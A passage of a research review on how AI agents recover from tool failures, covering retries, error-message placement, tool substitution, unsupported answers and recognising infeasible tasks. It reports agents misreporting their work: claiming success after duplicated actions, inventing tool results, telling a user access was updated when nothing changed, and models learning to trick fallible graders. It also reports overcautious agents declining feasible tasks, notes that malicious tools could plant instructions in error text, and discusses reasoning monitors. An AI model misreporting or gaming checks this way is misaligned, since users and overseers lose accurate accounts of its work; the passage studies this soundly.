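A better solution is an idempotency key, a label that the agent attaches to a request so that the service carries it out only once, even if it arrives several times. When Li offered keys on every action that needed one, duplicates after slow requests fell from 61% to 9% across four models. Nearly all the remaining duplicates came from agents that had left the key off their first attempt.

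Automatic retries by the harness are riskier, because the harness doesn't show the model that the first attempt failed. These retries lowered the share of runs with no duplicates and no missing actions from 72% to 50%. Users would rarely notice, since the agents reported success in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated something.

This objection to automatic retries is strong for payments and messages but weak for lookups. A harness can reasonably retry a tool automatically if the tool's developer has marked it as safe to repeat.

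### Correcting the call

Models often fail to correct a call even when the error names the mistake and one corrected call should be enough. In the client's ordinary format, five of the six models that Woo and colleagues tested made the correction in only 2% to 80% of cases. When the researchers added a sentence to the error telling the model to call again with the corrected value, the correction rate rose from 2% to 100% for Qwen3-8B and from 80% to 100% for Gemma 4 12B.

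A not-found result rarely shows what the mistake was, so the agent may need another call to find a better value. In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) built database functions that can save this call by suggesting the closest existing value when a name has no match. For example, a company registry could return "Did you mean Tarnbrooke?", which would save the agent a web search. Without such suggestions, the agent may try one spelling after another, using a call for each.

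### Switching to another tool

Wang and colleagues built their benchmark to test whether agents can find an alternative after a tool fails. It has 4,450 functions with uninformative names, such as function_987, and 830 test questions about databases. The agent searches the function descriptions, reads the documentation and writes code to call the functions it finds.

Every question has at least two solutions. To find the employees who report to a manager called Shelley, for instance, the agent can use a single function, or it can use one function to look up Shelley's employee number and another to list everyone who reports to that number.

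The harness created the failure by replacing the first useful function the agent tried with a version that always returned an error message, which stated that the function was unavailable and that the agent should try a different one. There was always another working way to complete the task.

The last four columns of the table divide each model's failures in the runs with a disabled function by type. "Finding" means the right function never appeared in the search results, and "selecting" means it appeared but the agent never used it. "Combining" means the agent used only some of the functions in a combination or used them in the wrong order. "Using" means the agent tried the right function but could not make it work.

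| Model | Correct, none disabled | Correct, one disabled | Finding | Selecting | Combining | Using |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% | 57% | 26% | 12% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% | 53% | 25% | 9% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% | 66% | 12% | 14% | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% | 61% | 26% | 7% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% | 59% | 18% | 12% | 11% |

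Accuracy fell by 19 to 30 points, so each model lost 37% to 45% of its successes. Backup routes with several calls were no harder overall than those with one. Ambiguous questions don't explain the loss either, because two models still lost about a third of their successes when the questions came with clarifying hints.

Finding the function was the most common problem for every model, but this breakdown includes questions that the agent would have failed anyway. Gemini failed 29% of questions with nothing disabled and 59% with one function disabled, so about half of its failures may be unrelated to the lost function.

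A version without the search step, where the prompt listed all the necessary functions, gives clearer evidence. Disabling one function barely affected Qwen's accuracy when the prompt listed only three. With 81 listed, most of them irrelevant, its accuracy with a disabled function fell below 40%. The agent could apparently carry out a backup plan, but often didn't pick the right functions for it from the longer list.

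Newer models have had similar trouble. In PlanBench-XL, GPT-5.4 succeeded on roughly 40% fewer tasks when only one route remained. Switching tools is therefore much more likely to work if the agent has already identified a substitute than if it has to search for one, and the search may also count against its budget.

### Asking, remembering or stopping

Agents in Li's test could ask a simulated operator whether an action had happened. The operator always answered truthfully after 15 simulated minutes. When they could not check for themselves, the six strongest models asked the operator in 87% of runs and duplicated the action in 13%. When they could check, they usually trusted the result and duplicated unprotected actions in about 30% of runs. Asking was therefore safer than an unreliable check, though a real person may be slower or less well informed.

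Offering automatic checks can also make an agent less likely to ask the operator. Li tried a harness that told GPT-6 Sol an automatic check would run before any repeated request. After slow requests, the model asked the operator in 3% of runs, down from 12% without the offer, and duplicates rose from 50% to 71%.

Answering from memory saves tool calls, but it works only if the fact is in the model's memory. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered from memory in *Search Engines Never Say No*, they were wrong about as often as they were right. An agent that falls back on memory should tell the user, who can then decide whether to check the answer. ToolMaze's warning prompt, reprinted in *Outcome Monitors*, forbids this fallback and requires every fact to come from a tool.

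An agent should stop when no remaining route is likely to work, and report what it tried and what is still missing. Woo and colleagues ran a coding agent with two models on six tasks in which a data service refused access. In 5 of the 12 runs, the agent wrote a results file despite having no data to put in it. When it was given a note explaining that neither retrying nor changing the arguments could fix the error, it reported the refusal in all 12 runs and wrote no file.

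The opposite mistake is to keep trying after every option has failed. When Wang and colleagues gave models only functions that could not answer the question, Llama 3.3 tended to give up early, while Qwen 2.5 generally kept trying.

### Two calls left at the registry

Suppose the agent looking for Tarnbrook Joinery's date of dissolution has used three of its five calls, the last on a registry search that didn't produce the date. The best use of the remaining two calls depends on what that search returned.

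| The registry's reply | Fourth call | Fifth call, if still needed |
|---|---|---|
| "Service unavailable" | Web search | The same registry search again |
| "Access token required" | Web search | A narrower web search, using names or places from the first |
| An error that names an invalid field | Registry search with that field corrected | Web search |
| "No record found" | Web search for the spelling and country | Registry search under the corrected name |

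For the unavailable service, invented odds show why the agent should use each tool once. Say that a repeat works 60% of the time, a second repeat after a failed one works 20% of the time, and a web search finds the date 40% of the time. Two repeats succeed with probability

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 68%,

while one repeat and one web search succeed with probability

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 76%.

After a failed repeat, the agent should switch to the other tool if that is more likely to get the answer than repeating the call again. The order doesn't change the 76%, but starting with the web search gives the registry time to recover.

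The order of the searches matters much more after a "no record found" result, because the web search can help the registry search but not the other way round. The agent also has no spare call to test whether the registry is faulty.

If a user is available, the agent should ask for the company's registration number before it uses either call. Searching by number would avoid the spelling problem and might answer the question in one search. Memory is a poor fallback for such an obscure firm. If both calls fail, the agent should stop and report where it searched and under which names.

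### Does it matter where the agent reads the error?

Woo and colleagues tested whether models behave differently after the same error when it appears in a different part of the conversation. They ran two controlled experiments on 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They compared the unchanged conversation with four ways of delivering one sentence of advice, for example that repeating the call should work. The note with this advice also restated the failed call and its error.

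| Form | Failed call and its error | What the harness adds |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Kept | Advice at the end of the error message |
| C2 | Deleted | Note and advice at the end of the user's request |
| C3 | Kept | The same note and advice in a new user message |
| C4 | Deleted | The same note and advice in a new user message |

The position of the advice made a large difference. After a temporary error, advice in the error message raised Qwen3-8B's rate of correct repeats only from 0% to 8%. With the note and advice in the user's request, the rate was 100%. Because the advice names the right action, these figures measure how well models follow advice.

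Deleting the failed call made Llama models keep calling tools when they should have stopped. After errors that no call could fix, Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of cases with the unchanged conversation, 2% with C2 and 100% with C3. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B stopped in 98% of cases with C3 and never with C2 or C4. C3 and C4 contain the same new message and differ only in that C4 deletes the failed call, so the deletion must be the cause.

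Whether Llama-3.1-8B stops calling tools seems to depend on whether its failed calls remain in the conversation. The model stopped in 59 of 60 cases when the failed call was kept and followed by a new user message. It stopped in none of 60 cases when the failed call was deleted, even with the instruction "Do not call any tool again." Deleting the failure may make the conversation look like a new request, to which the usual response is a tool call, but the experiments don't establish what happens inside the model.

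C3 is the safest choice overall, although C2 did about as well with models other than Llama. On failures inserted into real coding sessions, C3 raised the share of correct next actions by 34 percentage points compared with the unchanged conversation, to between 56% and 58%. However, C3 copies the tool's error text into a user message, where a model may give it more authority. A malicious tool could exploit this by putting instructions in its error text.

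Woo and colleagues then built C3 into the software that runs the model, using fixed rules to recognise errors and choose the advice. They tested it on ToolMaze's explicit errors with five of the models.

| Models | Error | Success without C3 | Success with C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three with 7–8 billion parameters | Transient | 2.7% | 28.3% |
| The same three | Permanent | 48.3% | 51.0% |
| Two with 32 and 70 billion parameters | Transient | 45.0% | 55.0% |
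| The same two | Permanent | 51.0% | 62.0% |

The average gains were 14.2 points for the smaller models and 10.5 for the larger ones. After a permanent error, stopping counted as success, so those gains don't represent more completed tasks. The rules gave correct advice for only 30% of the errors, wrong advice for 4% and none for the rest. When the advice was based on the actual error the harness had injected, success was another 17 to 19 points higher, even though the advice appeared in the less effective C1 position.

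C3 had no measurable effect on Kraishan's tasks. Scores changed by −1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger ones. This is probably partly because the rules gave no advice about missing tools, but advice based on the exact fault did not help either. The score depends on the final state after several requests, so one better decision may not change it. Kraishan's standard prompt also already encouraged agents to keep going.

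### Telling the agent which tools could help

C3 applies to errors that the software can recognise. For silent failures, *Outcome Monitors* describes a program that first learns from clean runs what each tool's replies normally look like. For example, a price should be positive, and the flight number in a reply should match the one in the request. When a reply breaks such a rule, the harness keeps the reply and attaches a notice with the broken rule and a list of tools that could help. If a temperature field contains text instead of a number, the list might include a second weather service. The agent can ignore the notice.

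On 80 of ToolMaze's harder tasks with silent failures, the notices raised completion from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. The prompt already contained ToolMaze's warning about faulty tools, so this gain was in addition to any benefit from the warning. After a notice, the agents switched to a listed substitute 49% of the time, used some other tool 34% of the time and retried 14% of the time.

The benefit seems to come from the list of tools. In a separate test, the harness attached the same general warning to every result, with or without the list. Agents completed 29 of 114 runs with no warning, 30 with the warning alone and 43 with both. Describing the broken rule had no measurable benefit, but the test was too small to rule out a modest one. The benefit of the list fits the results of Wang and colleagues, whose agents failed most often at finding the right function. ToolMaze publishes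 its substitutes, but an operator would usually have to write the list.

Notices are also limited by how well the program detects faults. It caught about 80% of ToolMaze's silent failures but only 46% of faults modelled on real production incidents, and only 6 of 27 when the error was inside plausible text. The notices did not improve completion on those faults, though about two thirds of the runs succeeded without notices. Notices can also do harm. On tasks with no fault, false alarms accompanied five extra failures, along with five extra successes.

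### Training agents to recover

Vuddanti and colleagues trained models on about 50,000 example runs, 80% of which contained a failure followed by a recovery. Their system, PALADIN, also has a bank of more than 55 example errors. When a tool fails, the system finds the most similar example and follows its recovery steps. The table shows the share of failures each model recovered from.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on successful runs only | PALADIN | PALADIN without the example bank |
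|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% | 32.8% | 89.7% | 61.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 37.7% | 33.5% | 94.7% | 73.3% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 51.4% | 96.1% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 49.2% | 79.8% | 48.6% |

Training on failures helped three of the models even without the example bank. Without the bank, Llama did no better than it did after training on successful runs, so its gain from PALADIN came entirely from looking up examples while it worked. Some models also took extra steps to recover. Gemma's average run grew from 2.1 steps to 3.2, which would matter to an agent with two calls left.

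These recovery rates are far higher than those in ToolMaze, but the two sets of results aren't comparable. GPT-5 wrote the example recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the results, so the scores may partly reflect how closely a model imitates the kind of recovery GPT-5 writes and scores highly. A test on real tools with an independent grader would show how much of the gain remains.

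## When do agents give answers their lookups do not support?

Agents give unsupported answers after failed lookups, after successful ones, and without looking anything up. In the tests below, the share of such answers ranges from zero to 87%, depending on the model and on what was missing.

Four behaviours lead agents to give answers their lookups do not support. Suppose again that an agent needs the date Tarnbrook Joinery dissolved, and it answers "14 March 2019".

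- **Not calling an available tool.** The agent never searches the registry but gives the date anyway.
- **Ignoring the result.** The registry returns 2 June 2020, and the agent still answers 14 March 2019.
- **Inventing a result.** The agent writes that the registry gives 14 March 2019, although the call failed or never took place.
- **Filling a gap from memory without saying so.** The registry has no record, and the agent gives a date it remembers from training as if it had looked it up.

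These behaviours can overlap, since an agent that skips the registry may also answer from memory. When a date appears in no tool result, even a full transcript usually doesn't show whether the agent remembered it or guessed it.

### How a correct answer can be unsupported

An answer key contains only the correct answer, so a lucky guess scores as well as a date from the registry. Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, measured support separately from correctness. Let *V* be everything the model has seen, *m* a possible value of the missing fact, and *a*(*V*, *m*) the correct answer if *m* is the true value. The missing fact matters if

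*a*(*V*, *m*) ≠ *a*(*V*, *m*′)

for at least two possible values *m* and *m*′. If the fact matters and the model still states an answer as established, that answer is unsupported. The check doesn't need the answer key. After "no record found", for example, what the agent has seen fits many dates of dissolution, so any date it states as established is unsupported.

In an experiment by Bronder, the open model Qwen3-32B answered 64 questions that each lacked a decisive fact, which a single tool call would have supplied. It got 54 right (84%), but its lookups supported only 43 of its answers (67%). The other 21 were guesses, of which 11 were right and 10 were wrong. Each question had two hidden versions, and the tempting answer was right in only one of them, so about half of the guesses should have succeeded. With other questions, guesses could succeed much more or less often.

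Bronder then had a program apply the check to each answer and fetch the missing fact whenever an answer was unsupported. With 21 extra calls, all 64 answers were correct and supported. A program that reacted only to wrong answers would have needed the answer key and would have left the 11 correct guesses unsupported.

An agent can also take the right action without support for it. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to refund a duplicate charge. If the agent checks a different charge for the same amount and then refunds the right one, nothing it looked up showed that the refunded charge was a duplicate. The paper's benchmark of 656 cases counts such a run as a failure. On cases that called for exactly one action, ten combinations of model and harness succeeded 31% to 61% of the time. The failures also include runs in which the agent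 stopped too early or used the wrong details, so not all of them are unsupported actions.

### What changed Qwen's unsupported answers?

Bronder's main experiment ran each of 256 new questions twice. Each question included a table of five candidates, and the model had to determine whether exactly one qualified. One important field in the table was marked as not supplied. Under the prompt's instructions, this meant unknown, not false, and the model could not make unstated assumptions. The prompt gave the exact location of the missing value, and the model was allowed one call to fetch it. The model could answer "not established" instead of naming a candidate.

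Qwen called the tool in 469 of the 512 first responses, reached the output limit in 4 and answered without a call in 39. In 33 of the 512 (6.4%), it presented a candidate as the established answer even though the missing value could have changed the answer.

Bronder returned to the point of each unsupported answer and continued the conversation with three tool replies. The replies had the same length and format and differed in only one character.

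| Meaning of the reply | What Qwen did |
|---|---|
| The missing value undermines the answer | Withdrew the answer in 33 of 33 cases |
| The missing value confirms the answer | Kept the answer in 33 of 33 cases |
| No value supplied | Kept the answer in 33 of 33 cases |

Qwen always withdrew its answer after decisive evidence and never did so after an extra turn with no new information. Bronder also changed what each character meant from question to question, so Qwen can't have simply withdrawn its answer whenever it saw a particular character. With 33 cases, the true withdrawal rate could still be as low as 91% after decisive evidence, or as high as 9% after an uninformative reply. The experiment did not test whether Qwen would also correct the opposite mistake, answering "not established" prematurely.

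The unsupported answers came from 31 of the 256 questions, and 29 of those had an unsupported answer in only one of their two runs. Running each question once would have found only about half of the 31.

How often agents give unsupported answers also depends heavily on the set-up. In the experiment with 64 questions, a third of Qwen's answers were unsupported. Gemma 4 31B called the tool in all 512 of its first responses, so it gave no unsupported answers to repair. Bronder ran Gemma with Qwen's sampling settings, and its result might change under the settings Google recommends. The questions were artificial, so these figures don't estimate how often agents give unsupported answers in ordinary use.

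### Do models use what a tool returns?

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) covers more models and more kinds of failure. It has 1,000 single questions in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate, 750 of which need a tool. When a model made a valid call, the harness returned an invented value chosen to contradict what the model might remember, such as an unexpected share price. The model then had to answer without making further calls. An answer from memory should rarely match the returned value by luck.

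Two language models and a rule-based program each labelled every response, and the majority label counted. The first four columns of figures cover the questions that needed a tool, and the last covers those that didn't. The table shows six of the 19 models.

| Model | Used the result properly | Made no valid call | Ignored the result | Invented details | Called a tool needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
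| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3% | 19.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

Grok 4.3 had the highest rate of proper use, 86.33%, although the top three models were too close to rank with confidence. Qwen3.6-27B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly equal rates but failed in different ways. After a valid call, Qwen misused the result about 1% of the time and Claude about 6%. Forcing a call on every question that needs one might bring Qwen close to 99%, if it handled the extra results equally well. The same change would leave Llama-3.1-8B at about 60%, because it so often ignored the results it received.

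Some of the missing calls were probably not decisions to skip the tool. Llama-3.1-8B called a tool on almost every question that didn't need one, but made no valid call on a fifth of the questions that did. It may have tried to call the tool and got the format wrong, which would get the same label as skipping it.

The reported rate of invented results is probably too low for another reason. Two models outside the main ranking, GLM-4-9B and Mistral-7B, made no valid calls, but some of their answers named a tool and gave plausible values. Soni counts these as missing calls, though a user would see an invented result. The software that reads Mistral's calls may be part of the reason it had no valid ones.

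The benchmark cannot measure silent use of memory separately. Soni notes that a value that contradicts the tool may come from memory or from some other process inside the model. Memory is a plausible cause in finance, where models ignored results most often, because a model might already have strong expectations about share prices and similar figures. Under the fixed rules alone, and excluding the two Llama models, the median model ignored 12% of results in finance and less than 1% in cybersecurity.

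The labels behind these percentages are somewhat uncertain because the three raters agreed only moderately on which responses ignored the result. Their agreement score was 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Under the fixed rules alone, Qwen3.6-27B led Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 3.6 points overall, so their tie depends partly on the labelling method.

ToolFailBench also treats the tool's result as correct whenever it conflicts with the model's expectations, which is fair here because the harness defines the correct value. But in the tests of silent failures, an agent did well when it questioned a strange result. A model trained only to do well on ToolFailBench might learn to repeat whatever a broken tool returns. The safest response to a surprising value is probably to report it, say it looks unusual and check it elsewhere if possible.

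### Broken browsers and missing images

In the deception section of its GPT-5 card, OpenAI reports that earlier models invented information when a browsing tool was unreliable, or answered questions about a missing image. To reduce this in gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI during training disabled tools, made them return error codes or removed important content from requests, then rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete the task.

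The table gives the share of responses that OpenAI classified as deceptive.

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about images, with the images removed | 87% | 9% |
| Coding tasks | 47% | 17% |

These are large improvements, but they come from tests that closely resemble the training. On AbstentionBench, a broader set of questions that are unanswerable, badly posed or missing information, gpt-5-thinking abstained in 53% of the cases where it should have, compared with 44% for o3. What gpt-5-thinking learned about broken tools seems to carry over only partly to other cases where it should abstain.

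OpenAI also checked a large sample of conversations that resembled real use, with a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. The monitor flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. In an internal test, 81% of its flags were correct and it caught 84% of the deceptive conversations. If deceptive responses are rarer in ordinary use than in that test, a larger share of the flags will be false alarms. The flags also cover many kinds of behaviour, some minor, so these percentages don't measure how often the models invented lookups.

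Results for later models are mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 showed some categories of deceptive behaviour more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking and others less often. It appeared to fabricate facts more often, though OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations caused false positives. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4.

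GPT-6 Astra appears to do better. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it showed about half as many signs of more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's tests also show a sharp fall in fabricated claims of completed work, according to Futurum Group's analyst summary, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. None of these later figures covers only cases with a broken browser or a missing image, so they can't be compared with the 11% and 9% for gpt-5-thinking.

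### Claims of work that never happened

When an agent's job is to change a record, the database shows whether its final message is true. ThinkingBox, a test system from Microsoft, compares the database after each run with the state it should be in. *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes an AI travel agent that tells a customer it has added a request for a quiet room, although the special-requests field is still empty.

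*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) includes the full record of a similar failure. An employee with read-only access to an internal application asked for permission to make changes. The agent tried to grant it, but the access service returned an error stating that the employee already had access to the application. The agent then told him, "I've updated your access accordingly." The database contained no new permission or support ticket. The agent should have removed the read-only access before granting permission to make changes. It may have taken the error to mean that the job was already done, so the false claim alone doesn't show an intention to mislead.

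False claims like this one are hard to count. Li and colleagues analysed 79,853 failed runs from 12 models on 507 business tasks. In 81% of them, the agent called at least one tool that changes records and then ended with a normal closing message that contained no question. In 10,889 of these runs (14% of all failures), the last tool reply was an explicit error.

Neither figure is a rate of false claims, because an agent can rightly fail the database check without making one. It can honestly report a failure and still end with a normal closing message. It can also take a wrong action and describe it accurately. In one run, an insurance agent granted a customer a third payment extension when the policy allowed two, and correctly told her that it had done so.

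ThinkingBox checks the final message in only 30 of the 507 tasks, and in some of those it checks only for a required disclosure. To count false claims, a grader would have to list every action the agent says it took and compare each one with the database. The necessary records already exist, so this should be feasible.

Agents have also made false claims of this kind outside ThinkingBox. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), the two countries' AI safety institutes, tested three agents in simulated workplaces and found mismatches between what the agents claimed and what they did. Their review of the runs was qualitative, so it does not show how often this happens.

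### What explains unsupported answers?

Agents may give unsupported answers because training rewards answering. OpenAI suggests that models may learn to sound confident or trick a fallible grader, even when their reasoning shows uncertainty, because success earns a high reward. A test that gives no points for either a wrong answer or an abstention creates the same incentive. The GPT-5 results fit this explanation, since deceptive responses fell most where OpenAI had rewarded honest admissions of failure. But gpt-5-thinking and o3 differ in many other ways. Training two copies of one model and rewarding such admissions in only one would better isolate the effect of the reward.

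Even that experiment would show only that the reward can reduce the behaviour. It would not prove that earlier rewards had caused it.

Another possibility is that the model doesn't notice that the lookup failed. This is plausible for silent failures, which agents often missed in the fault-injection tests. It is a weaker explanation for o3's answers after a broken browser returned an error code, because agents in Kraishan's test noticed most explicit failures, although they ran on models other than o3.

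A failure to notice the missing value is also a poor explanation for at least one of Qwen's answers. Qwen wrote in its reasoning that the missing field could change whether a second candidate qualified, then excluded the candidate because the field did not confirm it. This treats an unknown value as a "no", which the prompt had ruled out. The uninformative replies also count against this explanation. Each one came from the location of the missing value and supplied nothing, which should have drawn attention to the gap, yet Qwen never withdrew its answer. It may have repeated its earlier answer because it was already in the conversation.

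An agent that can tell when an action is justified may still fail to gather the evidence for it. Lin and colleagues asked models whether a proposed action should go ahead, be blocked or wait. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, judged 98% of these cases correctly but completed only 60% of the interactive cases that called for a single action. The interactive cases are harder because the agent has to find the evidence itself, so carelessness can't explain the whole gap.

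Instructions can also pressure an agent to answer. ToolMaze's standard prompt requires the agent to complete every part of the task. But agents can give unsupported answers without such pressure, as Qwen did when its prompt forbade guessing and allowed "not established". A fixed answer format might also encourage a model to fill in a blank field. In Soni's test, where every model had to follow such a format, at most 2.4% of responses to questions that needed a tool contained invented details.

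Wording is the easiest of the three explanations to isolate, because a researcher can change one sentence and keep the model and the question the same. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, adding advice to the search tool's reply made Claude Haiku 4.5 abstain much more often but barely changed Claude Sonnet 5.5, so wording leaves most of Sonnet's behaviour unexplained. The experiments described here cannot separate the effects of training from those of not noticing the gap. That would require testing models with known differences in training on gaps they had been shown to notice.

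The same uncertainty affects whether an unsupported answer can be called deceptive. OpenAI defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. By this definition, the agent that said it had updated the employee's access might count as deceptive even if it had misread the error. A stricter definition would require evidence that the model recognized its answer was unsupported and hid this.

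An agent that notices missing information does not necessarily know that its answer is unsupported. Qwen mentioned the missing field in its reasoning, but its final answer matched the faulty conclusion it had reached, so this looks like a reasoning error. A clearer case of knowingly giving an unsupported answer would be an agent that states in its reasoning that the registry search failed, then cites the registry in its answer anyway.

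That kind of evidence depends on reasoning that people or monitoring software can interpret. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to interpret than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so a misleading answer from the newer model may be harder to distinguish from an honest mistake.

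## Do agents recognise tasks their tools cannot complete?

Agents often keep going after losing a tool that the task requires. The strongest models in these tests noticed most missing tools, but some also declined tasks they could have finished. A test that measures only one of these mistakes can make a bad agent look good. For example, an agent that declines every task never makes the mistake of continuing without a required tool.

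### Removing a tool the task needs

Researchers usually test this by taking a solvable task, removing a necessary tool and observing what the agent does. For an early test, *ToolBeHonest* (2024), experts manually identified the tasks that the available tools could not solve. Leading models scored only 37% to 45% on recognising those tasks, according to *AgentAbstain*.

Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*, measured whether models noticed a missing tool separately from whether they completed the task. Their benchmark, FAIL-TaLMs, uses 906 real web tools and includes 575 tasks with a necessary tool removed. The researchers asked each model whether it had the right tools, and counted both "no" and "I don't know" as noticing. GPT-4o graded the final answers.

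| Model | Passed, all tools present | Passed, tool missing | Noticed the missing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67% | 25% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 28% | 6% |
| Llama 405B | 53% | 24% | 2% |
| Qwen-72B | 54% | 15% | 3% |
| Llama 70B | 31% | 7% | 36% |

FAIL-TaLMs also includes tasks in which the user's request lacks a necessary detail. Averaged over both kinds of problem, GPT-4o's pass rate was 4 points higher than Claude's, but its score for noticing the problem was 44 points lower. With missing tools alone, the gaps were 3 and 64 points. Judged by pass rates alone, the two models would have seemed equally good at handling a missing tool.

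GPT-4o's passes should also be treated with some caution. It passed 29% of the tasks when it had no tools, about as many as when one tool was missing, so it probably answered many of them from memory. The grader had the request, the tool outputs and the answer, but no reference answer to compare with, so a plausible but made-up answer could have passed.

Answering "yes" was sometimes reasonable, because in 261 of the tasks a person or a language model could easily have done the missing tool's job, such as adding 1 and 1. The other 314 tasks are a fairer test, because they lack tools that a person can't easily replace, such as a rocket simulator. On those, Claude noticed the missing tool 85% of the time and GPT-4o 9%, while Claude passed 9% of the tasks and GPT-4o 11%. Claude answered "no", which ended the task, in only 9% of cases, so most of its 85% came from answering "I don't know".

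### Does it help to let the agent ask a person?

Treviño and colleagues then gave the models another tool, which sent questions to a human helper. In tasks where the request lacked a detail, this tool raised Claude's pass rate from 31% to 61% and GPT-4o's from 36% to 61%. Both models asked for help in about 60% of those tasks.

When a tool was missing, the overall pass rates stayed at 25% and 28%. This is unsurprising for the rocket simulator, which the helper could not replace. The helper could have replaced the simpler tools, but the gains there were only 2 points for Claude and 1 for GPT-4o.

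One reason is that the models seldom asked for help. Claude asked in 19% of tasks with replaceable tools missing, and GPT-4o in 15%. With irreplaceable tools missing, Claude asked in only 27% of tasks, although it had expressed doubt about 85% of them. Noticing a missing tool and acting on it seem to be fairly separate skills. The result shows that offering human help to these models was not enough, but not that such help is useless after a tool failure.

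### Making solvable tasks infeasible

Choosing which tool to remove is hard because an agent may have another way to finish the task. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) automates this choice with a method called FeasiGen.

1. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 attempt tasks from four existing benchmarks. Each task has a fixed list of tools *T*.
2. For each task that all three solve, FeasiGen finds the tools they all used. If *Sⱼ* is the set of tools that model *j* called, the critical tools are *C* = *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂ ∩ *S*₃.
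3. FeasiGen removes the critical tools, which leaves the agent with *T* \ *C*.

For instance, if three models plan a purchase differently but all call the payment tool, that tool is critical. All three models could miss an unusual way to complete a task, so two annotators checked a sample of 283 tasks and confirmed that 94.7% were infeasible. In most of the other tasks that had a clear explanation, a remaining tool could do the removed tool's job. In one case, FeasiGen had removed a dictionary but left an encyclopedia and a search engine.

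The method produced 1,036 infeasible tasks. Cheng and colleagues told every model to first judge whether its tools were sufficient and, if not, to reply "STOP" and name what was missing. The prompt also prohibited workarounds and answers from memory. The nine models still wrongly continued on 23.5% to 73.9% of the infeasible tasks, averaged over the four benchmarks.

| Model | Solved the original tasks | Wrongly continued on infeasible tasks |
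|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.0% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% |

The two models that continued least also solved the fewest original tasks. They may have stopped on some tasks they could have solved, but Cheng and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

Their most striking result has the same gap. They split the work between a planner, which decides what the task needs, and an executor, which carries out the plan. Qwen3.5-122B alone wrongly continued on 57.8% of infeasible tasks. With Qwen3.5-122B as planner and GPT-OSS-120B as executor, the rate fell to 2.6%. Planning first may well expose missing tools, but they tested the pairs only on infeasible tasks, so a planner that rejected every task would have scored 0%.

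Cheng and colleagues also propose a joint score, which counts stops on infeasible tasks and successes on feasible ones. This is better, but it still rewards an agent for stopping on every task when infeasible tasks are common. On τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, they had 165 original and 107 infeasible tasks. An agent that always stopped would score 107/272, or 39.3%, which is higher than the 37.1% scored by the best of the nine single models.

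They report that models correctly completed hundreds of infeasible tasks (678 for Qwen3.5-9B) and suggest that the models had memorised answers from public benchmarks. This conclusion looks unreliable because, for every model and benchmark, these counts equal the number of wrongly continued runs, so they probably include failures. In a hand check of 100 such runs, 91% gave a final answer without calling any required tool, which would fit either memorised or invented answers.

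### Missing parameters and missing results

An agent may have the right tool and still lack the input or the result it needs. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests this with a simulated in-car voice assistant. The assistant has 58 tools and must follow 19 rules, such as asking the driver before it sends an email.

In 90 of the 240 tasks, the researchers removed something the assistant needed. If the driver wants to go to Paris, for example, the assistant may have no tool for finding routes, or the tool may no longer accept a destination, or it may return "unknown" instead of a list of routes. The assistant succeeds only if it admits that it can't do what the driver asked. A language model that plays the driver and knows what is missing judges whether the assistant admitted that it couldn't do the task.

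Reasoning models did better than non-reasoning models, which tended to invent something, but none handled more than about 60% of these tasks correctly in all three attempts. This standard is strict. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a score of 60% would correspond to a success rate of 84% per attempt. Even then, the assistant would fail about one time in six, for example by inventing a route, which would make it a poor assistant for a driver.

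### Pairs that differ in one respect

Every test so far can reward caution or persistence too much, depending on its mix of tasks. *AgentAbstain* avoids this by scoring tasks in pairs. Each pair has an original task that the agent should complete and an altered version on which it should decline or ask. The 263 pairs cover 42 simulated environments, such as online shops, file systems and travel bookings.

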